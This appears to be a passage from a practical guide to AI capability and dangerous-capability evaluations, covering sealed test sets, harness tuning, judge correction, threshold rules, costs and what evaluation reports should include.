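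If no similar tasks exist and software does the tuning, the tester can divide the 30 tasks into five groups, keeping each family of tasks in one group. The software tunes a harness on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then starts from scratch with a different test group until each group has been used once. The average score measures the tuning method rather than any one of the five harnesses. People can't do the tuning because they would remember tasks from earlier rounds.

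If human grading is too expensive for every answer, a cheap automated judge can guide the tuning while people grade a random sample of the sealed answers. Suppose the judge accepts 60 per cent of 250 sealed answers. People grade 50 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected one. The net error is four in 50, or 8 points, so the corrected score is 52 per cent. Its margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with 14 using the 50 human grades alone. The International Network recommends considering this kind of correction, known as prediction-powered inference.

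Feedback can also be part of the task, as when a programmer runs code before handing it over. The tester should then keep the hidden tests that grade the result separate from the tests the model can run. In a security task, the model should receive the target machine's message that a login succeeded, but it should receive the scorer's message that the flag is wrong only if a real attacker would have an equivalent check.

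A sealed set can leak through training data, a public website or a careless colleague. If it does, the tester should move the exposed task families to the development set and write replacements. If there is no time for that, the report should give separate scores for exposed and unexposed tasks. In tests for dangerous capabilities, removing tasks on suspicion alone could hide a real ability. METR recommends collecting specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before excluding a high-scoring task.

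Even a proper test run can expose the tasks, because an outside tester has to send them to the company that runs the model. UK AISI mentions one protection, a guarantee that the company will not log the tests. Testers can also keep the data where it is and bring the models to it. NIST, the US standards agency, offers such a service. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes voluntary tests on blind data in a closed environment. The first three use cases cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video.

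Testers need to set a rule in advance for results near a safety threshold. In the worked example, suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt. The interval reaches 60, or 62 after allowing for families, so the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. Under METR's protocol, the tester can either rerun all the tasks, correcting for early stopping, until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or treat the model as above the threshold.

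The correction is necessary because each extra check adds another chance that the test will end because of luck. For a model exactly at the threshold, checking a 95 per cent interval after each of five equal batches would wrongly place it below the threshold about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single check. Rerunning the same 250 tasks reduces only the effect of random variation between runs. To learn more about how the model does on other tasks of the same kind, the tester needs new task families.

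When another round of testing is too expensive, it is usually better to treat the model as above the threshold, since incomplete elicitation may already have made the score too low. A team that wants to keep tuning after a close result needs another sealed set, so a tester who expects a close result should hold some families in reserve.

Evaluators also need to be more careful when deciding how to handle failed runs near a threshold. A company advertising a model has an incentive to rerun failures, while one trying to stay below a safety threshold has an incentive to discard successes. If the score drops significantly after runs are removed or redone, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

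### What each safeguard costs

If every run in the worked example costs $2, the computing bill is $6,388.

| Part of the evaluation | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 12 harnesses on 150 tasks | 1,800 | $3,600 |
| First attempts on the sealed tasks | 250 | $500 |
| Simplest harness on the sealed tasks | 250 | $500 |
| Further fresh attempts without feedback | 308 | $616 |
| Further attempts with sham feedback | 303 | $606 |
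| Further attempts with real feedback | 283 | $566 |

Tuning takes more than half of the money, while the first attempts take about 8 per cent. Ending each task at its first success lowers the cost of the arms with several attempts. In practice, attempts with feedback would cost somewhat more than fresh ones, since the model has to read its earlier work.

Other safeguards mainly take staff time. Writing the plan and sorting the tasks into families might take a few days, and reading transcripts and checking the judge can take much longer. Saving settings and logging scores is largely automatic once the software is in place. The split also reduces precision, because the margin of error is about 6 points with 250 tasks in the final test and would be about 5 with all 400.

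The International Network regards it as an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. The costs above suggest keeping the written claim, the sealed set, the frozen settings, the fresh contexts and the log, because they protect the main score for little money. A tester who publishes an assisted score should also keep the fresh attempts without feedback, which accounted for 10 of the 18 points in the example. Testers can drop the sham arm unless they claim that the model learns from the content of the feedback.

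In an ordinary capability test, the tester can also save money by trying fewer harnesses. That is riskier in a test for dangerous capabilities, where it would usually be better to drop the sham arm and spend the money on larger token budgets for the hardest tasks. UK AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, so a tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

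Testing in stages saves money too. In 2024, UK AISI described a pilot approach that starts with automated tests lasting a few days. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of testing that includes manual elicitation and then, if necessary, to several weeks of work by experts. The quick tests may miss a capability, in which case the later stages would never start. UK AISI considered it an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the later ones.

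### What to report and what to look for

Published evaluations often leave out basic facts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers it examined in full text, only 18.4 per cent gave the date of the evaluation. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2 per cent reported whether the reasoning mode was on. The paper proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to close these gaps.

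A report on the worked example could fit the essential facts into one table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unaided first-attempt success on flag-finding tasks of this kind |
| System | Exact model version, provider, test dates, reasoning setting and harness version |
| Tasks | 150 for development and 250 sealed, split by family |
| Tuning | 12 harnesses tried; best development score 62% |
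| Budget | Tokens and time per attempt; one attempt for the main score |
| Feedback | None for the main score; up to three error reports for the assisted score |
| Judge | Automatic flag check; all failures and a sample of successes read by hand |
| Main result | 54%, 95% interval 48 to 60 (46 to 62 allowing for families) |
| Assisted result | 72% after four attempts; 66% with sham feedback; 64% with fresh attempts |
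| Looks at sealed scores | One, after all the arms had finished |
| Changes to the plan | Each change, with its date and reason, or "none" |

A reader who has only a published score can look for these signs that the tester mixed practice and test:

- The report describes improving the prompt or harness but mentions only one set of tasks.
- It gives the score of the "best" harness or run without saying how many the team tried.
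- It reports a pass rate without the number of attempts, or without saying what the model learned between them.
- The tester reran some failures after seeing the scores, and the report has no earlier rule for choosing which ones.
- The harness contains names, file paths or answers that would be useful only for particular test tasks.
- The final harness is newer than the first sealed score, and the report doesn't mention a second sealed set.
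- The score falls sharply on new tasks of similar difficulty.

The first four can result from careless reporting, and the log of scores would show whether the test itself was sound. Answers written into the harness are much stronger evidence, because rerunning the same tasks can't show what the system would do without those answers. A sharp fall on new tasks is harder to interpret, because the original tasks may have leaked into the model's training data even if the tester kept them sealed.
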